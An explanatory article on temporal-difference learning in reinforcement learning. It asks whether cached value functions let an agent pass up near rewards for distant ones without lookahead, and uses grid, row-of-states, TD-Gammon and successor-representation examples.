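# Do temporal-difference value functions give an agent foresight without lookahead?

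## Background: rewards, policies, values and lookahead

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. One family of reinforcement learning methods, temporal-difference learning, trains the agent to store an estimate of all the reward still to come for each situation, or for each action it could take there.

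An agent with good value estimates can pass up an immediate reward and head for a larger one that it cannot yet perceive. It does this without working out what will happen. It compares the stored values of a few actions and takes the action with the highest. We usually assume that a person who makes the same choice has thought ahead. Whether the agent's behavior counts as foresight depends partly on what the word means and partly on where the values come from.

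Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, illustrate the effect with a five-by-five grid in which the agent moves one cell north, south, east or west. Any move from cell A, the second from the left in the top row, gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom of the same column. Any move from cell B, the fourth from the left in the top row, gives a reward of 5 and takes the agent two cells down. From any other cell, bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, and all other moves give 0.

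From the cell directly below B, the agent can step north into B and receive a reward of 5 on its next move. Its best course is to go west instead, reaching A in three moves and receiving 10 on the fourth. Its only input is the cell it occupies, so it can't see either reward. The values Sutton and Barto print imply that a fully trained agent would store 17.8 for going west from this cell and 17.5 for going north. To choose, it only compares these two numbers, and it goes west because 17.8 is larger.

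### States, rewards and returns

The state is the information the agent has about its surroundings at a given moment, such as the cell in the grid or the position in a board game. In each state the agent takes an action, then receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy may involve chance, such as going north 70% of the time. A policy is reactive if it maps the present input to an action without simulating what would follow.

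Reward is the immediate benefit of being in a state, while value also counts the rewards that are likely to follow. A state that always brings a low reward may still have a high value because states with higher rewards regularly follow it. The agent's objective is to maximize its total reward over the long run, so the designer has to choose rewards that add up to the intended goal. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game.

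The long-run total needs an exact definition. The return, G, is the sum of all later rewards, with later ones weighted down:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. Only the next reward counts if γ is 0, while all rewards count equally if γ is 1, which works for tasks that end, such as a game. In a task that goes on forever, an undiscounted sum can be infinite, which leaves the agent with nothing sensible to maximise. Any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. For example, an endless stream of rewards of 1 has a return of 1/(1 − γ).

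The usual rule of thumb is that an agent's objective reaches about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps when the discount factor γ is 0.99. At that discount factor, a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%.

| Discount factor | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Weight after 10 steps | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
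|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 35% | 0.003% | practically nil |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but with less weight. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and later steps carry the rest. A reward 1,000 steps away can still affect a choice, but it has to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to count as much. The horizon is measured in steps, so its duration depends on how often the agent acts. A hundred steps take ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and more than three months for a program that makes one decision a day.

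How patient the agent looks depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Sutton and Barto's grid uses γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.5, the preference in the cell below B reverses. North is then worth about 2.9 and west about 1.3, so the agent takes the nearby 5. The designer made that choice when setting γ. A high γ sets only how much a distant reward should count, and does not guarantee that the agent has learned to predict that reward correctly.

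### Values and the Bellman equation

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The expected return is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probability.

Both numbers depend on a policy. Cell A is worth 24.4 to an agent that acts as well as possible. It is worth only 8.8 to an agent that moves at random, less than the immediate reward of 10, because the random agent lands at the bottom of the grid and keeps bumping into the edge. If the agent in the cell below B chose its move using the random policy's values, north would score about 4.8 and west about 2.1, so the agent would head for B. Stored values can therefore favour the distant reward only if they describe a policy that goes on to collect it.

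Calculating a value from its definition looks hopeless, since the sum may have no end. The way out is that returns at successive moments overlap. Take γ outside a bracket and the return becomes

G = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + γ²R₄ + …)

The bracket is simply the return as seen from one step later. If one averages both sides, the same relation holds between values:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

E stands for the expected value, r for the next reward and s′ for the next state. This is the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value expected of the state that follows. Written out in full, the average runs over what the agent might do and how the environment might respond:

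V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · p(s′, r | s, a) · [ r + γV(s′) ], summed over all a, s′ and r

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that next state s′ and reward r then follow. For the best possible policy the equation takes a slightly different form, because the agent will pick the best next action a′ and not an average one:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum taken over a′

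We can check this on the grid. Leaving A gives a reward of 10 and leads to the bottom cell of the column, which has a value of 16.0 under the best policy, so the value of A is 10 + 0.9 × 16.0 = 24.4. The 16.0 already includes the discounted rewards from every later return to A, so we can confirm the 24.4 from one reward and one later value, without writing out the infinite sum.

The shortcut depends on the later value being correct, so if 16.0 is wrong, 24.4 is wrong too. But the equation must hold in every state at once. The grid's 25 cells give 25 equations in 25 unknowns, which have exactly one solution for a given policy with γ below 1. Values that satisfy all 25 equations are therefore the correct long-run sums, even though each equation covers only one step. Temporal-difference learning uses this by moving each estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate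 for the next state.

The equation also explains how a choice based on local numbers can be right in the long run. Computer scientists call a procedure greedy if it takes whatever looks best at the moment. Such procedures are normally short-sighted, but an agent that is greedy with respect to the optimal values acts optimally over the whole future, because those values already include the consequences of later behaviour.

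These ideas come from both optimal control and machine learning. Richard Bellman and others developed the Bellman equation in the mid-1950s for problems of optimal control. Their methods for solving it, known as dynamic programming, generally need a complete description of the system. In machine learning, Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program corrected its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the next. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, presented this principle as a general way to learn predictions and proved that it converges in important special cases. Christopher Watkins combined the two approaches in 1989 with Q-learning, which estimates the optimal action values directly from experience. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying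 every action in every state and stores each value separately. The proof doesn't cover most large modern systems, because they use neural networks instead of tables of separate values.

### Two ways to choose an action

A model is knowledge an agent can use to simulate which states and rewards follow from which actions. An agent with a model can choose by lookahead, which means working out possible futures at the moment of choice and picking an action by their results. A classical chess program does this with a search tree. It generates possible continuations from the current position, estimates how good the positions at the ends of the branches are, and carries those estimates back through the tree to evaluate the moves available now. It then plays the best move and discards the calculation. Another method, the rollout, simulates many futures from each candidate action and averages the returns.

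The alternative is to use cached values, which the agent learned earlier and stored. Reading them takes almost no time, whereas a strong chess program may need to search for seconds or minutes before each move. But search focuses on the current situation and can compensate for errors in the stored values. Sutton and Barto note that deeper search usually produces better choices when the model is perfect and the values are imperfect.

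An agent that has only state values (V) needs a one-step model to choose an action, because it must know where each action leads before it can compare the results. An agent with action values (Q) can choose without a model. As Sutton and Barto put it, the action-value function "effectively caches the results of all one-step-ahead searches". Storing Q takes a larger table, with an entry for every action in every state.

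Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player keeps a table with an estimated probability of winning for each board position, starting at 0.5 for every undecided one. On its turn, it looks up the positions that its possible moves would produce and usually plays the move with the highest estimate. After each such move, it shifts the estimate for the earlier position towards the estimate for the later one. After enough games, it sets traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent. Sutton and Barto find it striking that the player achieves "the effects of planning and lookahead" without a model of the opponent and without searching through sequences of moves. Their description is fair, but the player does use the rules of the game to look one move ahead, which an agent that chooses actions by their Q values does not do.

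### Training without a model, acting without lookahead

The term "model-free" covers two claims that can each be true without the other, and discussions of foresight go wrong when they confuse them. The claim about training is that the agent learned its values from real experience, with no model to generate extra practice. The claim about acting is that the agent simulates nothing when it chooses an action.

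Dyna-Q, a design from Sutton's work around 1990, uses a model during training but acts without lookahead. After every real step, the agent records the resulting reward and next state, then replays remembered transitions and updates its action values as if they had just happened. Sutton and Barto tested it in a maze with 47 open cells. Without replay, the agent needed about 25 episodes (runs from start to goal) to reach nearly the best possible performance. Replaying five transitions per real step cut this to about five episodes, and replaying fifty cut it to three. Apart from occasional random moves, all of these agents chose the action with the highest value in a table for the current state. Sutton and Barto call this use of a model background planning, as opposed to planning at decision time.

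TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, is close to the reverse case. It learned its values by temporal-difference learning over many games of self-play, but it chose moves by searching a few steps ahead. The search used the known odds of the dice and assumed that the opponent would play the moves TD-Gammon rated best. Tesauro found that deeper search gave better moves, so some of the program's skill came from ordinary lookahead rather than from the stored values.

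The deep Q-network (DQN), which a team at Google DeepMind trained on 49 Atari video games, has no model of the games it plays. It did not learn to predict the next frame, and it does not search through future frames. Its neural network takes the last four frames of the screen and outputs an action value for each possible joystick command. The program then issues the command with the highest value, except when it makes a random move to explore.

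An agent like DQN is therefore a better test of foresight without lookahead than TD-Gammon, and also a better test than Dyna-Q if simulation during training counts as lookahead. Even DQN leaves some doubt, because it computes its values with a neural network. A table can only return what training stored in it, but a network carries out a long computation between input and output. The term "model-free" describes how the network got its weights, so it leaves open whether that computation includes some form of lookahead.

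## How temporal-difference learning brings a distant reward into a present choice

The grid agent described above already had correct values. A new agent's table starts with arbitrary numbers, usually zeros, and temporal-difference learning makes a small correction after every step.

### The TD(0) update

The simplest version, TD(0), changes one stored value per step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

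The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the stored V(s). The state the agent has just left is s, the state it has entered is s′, the reward it received on the way is r, and the discount factor is γ. The learning rate α (alpha), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of the error each update corrects. With α = 0.1, the stored value moves a tenth of the way towards the new estimate.

That new estimate, r + γV(s′), is the target of the update. De Asis (2024), in *Explorations in the Foundations of Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a sampled reward combined with a guess about everything after it. The whole bracket is the TD error, often written δ. It is positive when the step went better than V(s) predicted and negative when it went worse.

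The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with two substitutions. It uses one observed step instead of the average over all possible steps, so the agent needs no model. It also uses the stored estimate V(s′) instead of the true value, which the agent doesn't know. Correcting one estimate towards a later estimate is called bootstrapping.

Monte Carlo methods instead wait for the end of the episode and use the actual return. Sutton and Barto compare the two approaches using a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes, the commuter is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. A Monte Carlo learner can't correct the original 30-minute estimate until the commuter gets home, while a TD learner can start moving it towards 50 immediately.

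### A reward at the end of a row

Suppose five states, s1 to s5, are arranged in a row. An agent starts in s1 and moves one state to the right on each step. Leaving s5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.5, and all values start at 0.

On the first pass, the agent leaves s1 with a reward of 0 and enters s2, which has a value of 0. The target is 0 and the stored value is 0, so nothing changes. The same happens in s2, s3 and s4. On leaving s5 the agent receives 1, and since no state follows, the target is 1. V(s5) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

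On the second pass, leaving s4 still earns no reward, but it leads to a state with a value of 0.5. The target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so V(s4) rises halfway, to 0.225. On the third pass, V(s3) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101. In each pass, the agent updates a state before it updates the next one, so the effect of the reward moves back only one state per pass and reaches s1 on the fifth.

| After pass | V(s1) | V(s2) | V(s3) | V(s4) | V(s5) |
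|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.652 | 0.728 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Final values | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each final value is 0.9 times the value to its right, so V(s1) is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. At these values every TD error is zero, so learning stops. The reward of 1 never entered an update of V(s1) directly, because the target for s1 was always 0.9 times the current V(s2).

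Suppose the agent in s1 can either take a reward of 0.5 at once, which ends the episode, or go on to s2. An agent that considered only the next reward would take the 0.5, because going on brings no reward for four steps. The trained agent compares 0.5 with 0.656 and goes on.

This comparison doesn't involve s5. If the agent has stored a value for each of its two actions in s1, it just picks the action with the larger value. We could erase everything it has learned about s2, s3, s4 and s5, and it would still go on when placed in s1. s5 affects the choice only through how the agent learned the number 0.656, which came from V(s2), which came from V(s3), and so on down the row.

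That history takes a while to build up. The estimate for going on first exceeds 0.5 on the twelfth pass, when it reaches 0.529. An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate would settle on the 0.5 early and never find out that going on is better. If it instead picked one of the two actions at random in 10% of episodes, it would at first go on in only about 5% of episodes and would need about 240 episodes to complete twelve passes. Its later choice to go on depends on having completed the whole path many times while its estimates still favored taking the 0.5.

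### Q-learning and Sarsa

An agent with a choice of actions usually learns action values. The two standard updates differ in a single term. Q-learning uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], with the maximum taken over a′

and Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

The name Sarsa lists the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action.

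Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the return that follows an action, which depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. Q-learning estimates the return if the agent always takes the highest-valued action from the next state on, even while the agent is exploring and often does something else. Sarsa estimates the return from the agent's actual behavior, including its random moves. Researchers call Q-learning off-policy, because it learns about one policy while the agent follows another, and Sarsa on-policy.

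The difference can reverse a choice. Suppose that s2, s3, s4 and s5 each have an exit that gives no reward, and that the agent takes it by accident 10% of the time while exploring. Q-learning's estimate for going on from s1 is still 0.656, because it doesn't count the accidents. Sarsa's estimate shrinks by a further 10% at each of the four states and settles around 0.43. The Q-learning agent therefore prefers to go on, while the Sarsa agent prefers the reward of 0.5. Sarsa's estimate matches what the agent will collect while it keeps exploring, whereas Q-learning's matches what it would collect if it stopped.

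Sutton and Barto found the same difference in a grid where the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gave a reward of −1, and falling off gave −100 and sent the agent back to the start. A Q-learning agent and a Sarsa agent each moved at random with probability 0.1 on each step. The Q-learning agent learned the path along the edge and occasionally fell off because of its random moves. The Sarsa agent learned a longer path further from the edge and did better during training. If the random moves were gradually phased out, both agents would end up on the shortest path.

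### Spreading the reward faster

One state per pass is slow, and a path of a thousand steps would need a thousand passes before its first state changed at all. The n-step return speeds this up by using several real rewards before it falls back on a stored value:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿV(the state n steps later)

With n = 1, this is the TD(0) target. If the n steps reach the end of the episode, the target contains no stored value and the method becomes Monte Carlo. In the row of five states with n = 2, the first pass changes the values of s4 and s5, and the third pass changes that of s1. With n = 5, the first pass changes every state's value, and V(s1) rises to 0.328, half of 0.656.

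The agent has to wait n steps before it can make an n-step update. Eligibility traces avoid the wait. The agent keeps an extra number for each state, its trace, which measures how recently the agent was there. On every step, all traces shrink by a factor of γλ, and the trace of the state the agent is leaving rises by 1. The agent then corrects all states at once, each in proportion to its trace:

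V(s) ← V(s) + α · δ · trace(s), for every state s

The parameter λ (lambda), from 0 to 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. With λ = 0, the method is called TD(0), and only the state just left has a trace. With λ = 1, the corrections add up to roughly what Monte Carlo would make. De Asis interprets a value in between as the probability that, after each reward, the return continues to the next real reward instead of ending there with a stored value.

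With λ = 0.9 in the row of five states, the only TD error on the first pass occurs when the agent leaves s5, and it equals 1. By then the traces from s5 back to s1 are 1, 0.81, 0.66, 0.53 and 0.43. The learning rate is 0.5, so this pass raises V(s1) to 0.215.

| Method | V(s1) after the first pass | Pass on which V(s1) first changes | Pass on which V(s1) first exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 0 | 5 | 12 |
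| Two-step returns | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Traces with λ = 0.9 | 0.215 | 1 | 4 |
| Five-step returns (Monte Carlo) | 0.328 | 1 | 3 |

Monte Carlo looks best here only because nothing in the row is random. In a noisier environment, a long return contains many chance events, so its average takes longer to settle. But bootstrapping from poor early estimates also slows learning. In Sutton and Barto's tests on a row of 19 states, where the agent moved left or right at random, intermediate values of n gave the most accurate predictions.

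Bootstrapping also has an advantage unrelated to noise in a single return, because it lets a state's value draw on episodes that never visited that state. Sutton and Barto show this with eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with a reward of 0, and ends with another 0. The other seven start in B and end at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with 0. B was followed by a reward of 1 in six of the eight episodes, so its value should be 0.75. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only episode that visited A had a return of 0. TD(0), repeated on these eight episodes until its values settle, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B with no reward on the way and B's value is 0.75.

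We would get the same answer by building a model from the eight episodes and calculating A's value from it, but the TD learner doesn't store a model. It gives A a high value by joining a step from one episode to the outcomes of others, even though no visit to A has ever led to a reward. This is generalization, though of a limited kind. It relies on B being the same situation however the agent got there. If arriving from A makes a reward from B less likely, the Monte Carlo answer of 0 may be closer to the truth.

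A trace records where the agent has just been, and an n-step return combines rewards it has already received with a stored value, so neither involves imagining anything. Both affect only how quickly the values improve, and the agent doesn't use them when it chooses an action.

### What the agent needs at the moment of choice

People often describe temporal-difference agents in general as choosing without lookahead. Whether this is true depends on what the agent has stored.

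An agent with only state values needs a one-step model to choose. In s1, it has to know that going on leads to s2 with a reward of 0, and that the other option gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. It can then calculate 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 for going on and compare this with 0.5. This counts as lookahead, though only to the next state.

An agent with action values skips the calculation and compares the stored 0.656 and 0.5. The step from s1 to s2 influenced the stored values during training, when the agent actually took it.

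A policy trained with a critic needs even less. In this actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, stored as a probability for each action in each state, and the critic is a table or network of state values. If the actor still picks each option in s1 half the time, the critic's value for s1 is the average of 0.656 and 0.5, or 0.578. When the agent goes on, the TD error is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.578 = +0.078. When it takes the 0.5, the error is 0.5 − 0.578 = −0.078. Training makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one, so the agent learns to go on nearly every time.

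After training, we could delete the critic without changing the agent's behavior. In s1, the agent no longer compares two values and has only a strong tendency to go on. Its policy is plainly reactive, yet the agent passes up a reward of 0.5 now for 1 later, just as the other two agents do.

### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, the best-known early success of temporal-difference learning, used V to choose its moves in backgammon. In this game, two players roll dice and race their checkers around the board in opposite directions. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains why search, the usual approach to board games, fails in backgammon. There are 21 possible dice rolls per turn and about 20 legal moves for each, so every further turn of search multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. The game also has more than 10²⁰ states, far too many to store a value for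 each in a table.

Tesauro trained a neural network to estimate the outcome of a game from any position, using TD(λ) on games the program played against itself. The only reward came at the end of the game, and there was no discounting. The TD error was therefore just the difference between the network's estimates for two successive positions or, at the end, between the actual result and the last estimate.

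The network started with random weights, and its first games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in a normal game between people. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the locations of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and received hand-made features of the position.

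To choose a move, TD-Gammon generated every position it could legally reach with its dice roll, had the network score each one, and played the move with the best score. The rules of backgammon determine exactly where each move leads, so the program didn't have to learn this. Tesauro points out that in other applications, such as motor control, a robot may first have to learn how its commands change its surroundings. TD-Gammon also needed no model of the opponent for this one-move choice, because the network's score for the position after the program's move already accounted for the opponent's likely replies.

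TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, where a point is the stake for a normal win. Strong play often depends on smaller differences than that. Tesauro argues that the program could still choose well because the positions reachable with a single roll look very similar, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and the error cancels out when the program compares them. A cached value can therefore be quite wrong as a prediction and still produce the right choice.

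Version 1.0 looked no further than its own next move. In 1991 it played 51 games against three of the world's best players and lost 13 points, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 added the deeper search described earlier, but only for the most promising moves. It lost 7 points in 38 games. Version 2.1 lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. We can't determine from these results how much the search contributed, because the later versions had also trained on far more games and luck can greatly affect the score over a few dozen games of backgammon.

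*Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) more clearly separates the contributions of learned judgment and lookahead. It reports that TD-Gammon's positional judgment rivals that of human experts without lookahead, and that the program surpasses even the best human players with shallow lookahead. "Without lookahead" must still include scoring the positions one move away, since the program had no other way to choose a move, so strictly speaking even this setting involves one step of lookahead.

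Expert analysis supports the same conclusion. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top-ranked players, studied dozens of TD-Gammon's games. He thought it was better than people in unclear positions that call for judgment, but weaker in some technical positions where a person can calculate the right play. Tesauro expected a search one level deeper to remove many of its technical endgame errors. Most of TD-Gammon's skill seems to have come from its learned values, with search correcting them where exact calculation matters.

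### When the values become correct

TD-Gammon had no guarantee that its values would become correct. Tables do have one, under fairly demanding conditions. For a fixed policy, the values in a TD(0) table converge to the true values with probability 1 if:

- the number of states is finite and the rewards are bounded;
- the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time;
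- γ is below 1, or every episode is certain to end;
- the agent keeps returning to every state without limit;
- the learning rates for each state add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition is that the learning rate must shrink enough for the effects of chance to average out, but not so quickly that learning stops before the values are right. Using α = 1/n on the nth visit to a state satisfies both requirements. With a constant learning rate, the values generally keep fluctuating around the right answer. A constant rate of 0.5 works for the row of five states because every pass is identical.

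Q-learning needs the same conditions on the environment and learning rates, and Watkins and Dayan's proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action indefinitely. Under these conditions, Q-learning's estimates converge however the agent otherwise chooses its actions. To reach the optimal values, Sarsa also needs the agent's exploration to decline toward zero without ever stopping. One way to do this is to take a random action with probability 1/t at step t.

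These guarantees apply only in the limit of endless experience. After any finite amount of training, the values may still be inaccurate, and errors can build up over long chains of states. De Asis reviews a further problem, the "deadly triad" of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation, which means estimating values with a formula or network instead of storing each one separately. When all three are combined, the estimates can grow without bound, even in a small problem whose true values the formula could represent exactly. DQN combines all three, so the convergence proofs for tables don't explain its good experimental results on Atari games.

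## What a cached value contains and what it leaves out

Even a fully converged value is only a single number, or scalar. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, define caching as linking an action or situation to "a scalar summary of its long-run future value". They add that cached values are "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

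Daw and colleagues use a common experiment with rats as their example. A hungry rat presses a lever, which drops a food pellet into a tray, and then goes to the tray and eats. They draw this task in two ways. The first is a tree, in which pressing the lever at the start leads to "food delivered", going to the tray then leads to "food obtained", and doing either at the wrong moment leads to no reward. The second leaves out the outcomes and gives only a number for each action in each situation. At the start, pressing the lever has a value of 1 and going to the tray has a value of 0. Once the food is delivered, these values are reversed. A rat that acted on these four numbers would do everything right, though the numbers contain no information about food in particular.

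Now suppose that one agent lives in this world and another in a world where the lever releases a coin. Eating the pellet gives a reward of 1, and so does picking up the coin. With a discount factor of 0.9, both agents store 0.9 for pressing the lever at the start, because the reward comes on the second step. The rest of their tables match too, so swapping the tables would not change how either agent behaves.

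Some of this loss happens before any learning, because the reward signal turned both food and money into a 1. The value then combines amount, probability and delay into one number. A stored 0.9 could also stand for an even chance of 1.8 on the next step, a certain reward of about 1.23 on the fourth step, or 0.09 on every step forever.

Someone who knows the reward and the discount factor can sometimes work backwards from a stored value to the value of the next state. In the five-by-five grid, an agent in the cell below B stores 17.8 for going west, a move that gives no reward. Dividing by the discount factor, 0.9, gives 19.8, which must be the value of the next cell. But three cells in the grid have that value, so they can't tell from the table where the move leads.

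*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this looseness value equivalence. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if it produces the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. With only one value function in the set, a step that always leads to a state worth 1 is equivalent to a step that leads to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0 with equal probability. The paper presents this as useful for planning, since the model only has to suit the policies and value functions the agent will use. Such a model can ignore whatever has no bearing on the task, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out. An agent with a model may therefore still be unable to tell a pellet from a coin, if the model only had to get the values right.

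### How a value can match a model that nobody stored

A cached value can still draw on a lot of evidence. In the earlier example of eight episodes, Monte Carlo gave state A a value of 0 and TD(0) gave it 0.75. In batch training, the learner adds up the corrections from all eight episodes, applies the total, and repeats until the total is zero.

Without discounting, the TD errors for state B add up to 6 × (1 − V(B)) + 2 × (0 − V(B)), or 6 − 8V(B), which is zero when V(B) is 0.75. The only error for A is V(B) − V(A), so V(A) settles at 0.75 too.

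Monte Carlo fits the past data better because its prediction for A has no error on the only episode that visited A. TD(0)'s prediction matches the one from a model fitted to all eight episodes.

Sutton proved in 1988 that this holds generally. With repeated training on any finite set of episodes, batch TD(0)'s predictions converge to the values implied by the maximum-likelihood model, whatever values it started with. That model is the one that makes the observed data most probable, and here it uses the observed frequencies as probabilities. Convergence requires a small enough learning rate. The lists of numbers that describe the states must also be linearly independent, meaning that no state's list is a weighted sum of the others. A table with a separate entry for each state always meets this second condition.

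For a table, the reason takes only one line. Suppose state s occurs d times in the data, with an average reward of r̂(s) on leaving it, and a fraction p̂(s′|s) of those visits lead to s′. The corrections to V(s) in one run through the data then add up to

α · d · [ r̂(s) + Σ p̂(s′|s) V(s′) − V(s) ], summed over all s′

The average temporal-difference error at a state s, taken over the observed transitions, is zero only if V(s) satisfies the Bellman equation with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. When it is zero for every state, the table holds the value function of the model fitted to those frequencies, even though the learner never stored them.

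Sutton also tested whether these values predict better. Each walk started in the middle of a row of five states and moved left or right at random until it left the row. The learner had to predict the probability of leaving on the right, and it was trained on 100 sets of ten walks each. When it went through each set repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing, λ = 0 gave the most accurate predictions and λ = 1 the least accurate, although λ = 1 minimizes the error on the training walks. After a single pass through the data, the best λ was about 0.3, because one pass was too short for TD(0) to spread its corrections across the states. The theorem describes the values TD(0) converges to, and an agent that sees each experience only once may still be far from them.

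Fitting the model explicitly would take much more memory, because it needs a count for every pair of states. With 1,000 states, that would be a million counts, while TD(0) stores 1,000 values.

But the agent can't recover the model from the values. The step from A to B helped produce A's value of 0.75, yet a state that ended the episode immediately, with a reward of 1 three times in four, would have the same value.

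### Habits, models and the successor representation

Psychologists call behavior habitual if it continues after its outcome has lost its worth, and Daw and colleagues count choices based on cached values as habits by this definition. A cached value still differs from a bare habit, which is a stored action with no value attached. The actor that kept working after we deleted its critic had only a bare habit.

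The difference would appear if the designer changed the early reward in the row of five states. An agent with cached values stores 0.656 for going on from s1 and 0.5 for taking the early reward. If the designer raises the early reward to 0.7 and writes the new number into the table, the agent immediately switches to taking it. An agent with a bare habit stores only "go on", so it has nothing to compare with the 0.7. It also can't calculate a TD error, so it can't tell whether a step went better or worse than usual.

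Unlike a cached value, a one-step model specifies that s1 leads to s2 with no reward, that s2 leads to s3, and so on. The agent has to calculate the 0.656 from these transitions.

The successor representation lies between a value and a model. It is a table, M, with a row and a column for every state. As Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, define it, the entry M(s, s′) is the discounted time the agent expects to spend in s′ if it starts in s and follows its policy:

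M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the state after t steps, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if that state is s′ and 0 otherwise. In the row of five states, an agent starting in s1 is in s1 now, in s2 one step later, and so on, so the first row of the table is 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which an animal always runs from left to right along a track. Every entry for a place behind the animal is 0, because it never goes back.

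To get from M to values, let r(s) be the average reward the agent receives on leaving s. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of these rewards. We can add them up step by step, as before, or we can first collect all the visits to each state and then multiply by what a visit pays:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) ] = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

The first sum runs over time and the second over states. In matrix form this is

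V = M r

In the row of five, only leaving s5 gives a reward, so V(s1) = 0.656 × 1, the same value as before. If the reward of 1 were at s3 instead, the same row of M would give V(s1) = 0.81 with no further learning about the route. M caches where the agent will go, and r separately specifies the reward it gets there. The food world and the coin world can share one M and differ only in r.

An agent can learn M by temporal-difference learning, because M has a Bellman equation of its own:

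M = I + γPM

P is the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy. I is the identity matrix, which counts the present visit. Each column of M is the value function the agent would have if one particular state gave a reward of 1 and every other state gave 0. Blier and colleagues point out that the agent can therefore start learning M before receiving any reward, whereas an ordinary TD learner whose values all start at zero learns nothing until the first reward arrives.

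M depends on the policy as much as V does. If an agent has always moved right, its table won't help it work out where turning around would lead. Each entry also combines probability and delay in a single number. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit two steps from now or a 90% chance of one on the next step.

If we knew γ and the whole table M exactly, we could rearrange the equation to get P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, which gives every one-step transition probability under the policy. The agent does not do this when it multiplies M by r. It has stored enough to recover a model but never uses what it stored as one, a situation that comes up again below.

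Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a cheaper compromise. Their agent learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food and water, using ordinary TD learning. It then adds these values together, each weighted by how much the agent currently needs that type:

V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s), where mᵢ is the current weight of reward type i

The agent can now tell the food world from the coin world, because pressing the lever has a value of 0.9 for food in one and 0.9 for money in the other. In a six-by-six grid with three types of reward, storing these values takes 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for a successor representation. Millidge and colleagues report similar performance with much less memory. However, the agent can only distinguish types of reward it learned separate values for, and it still has no record of the path to any of them.

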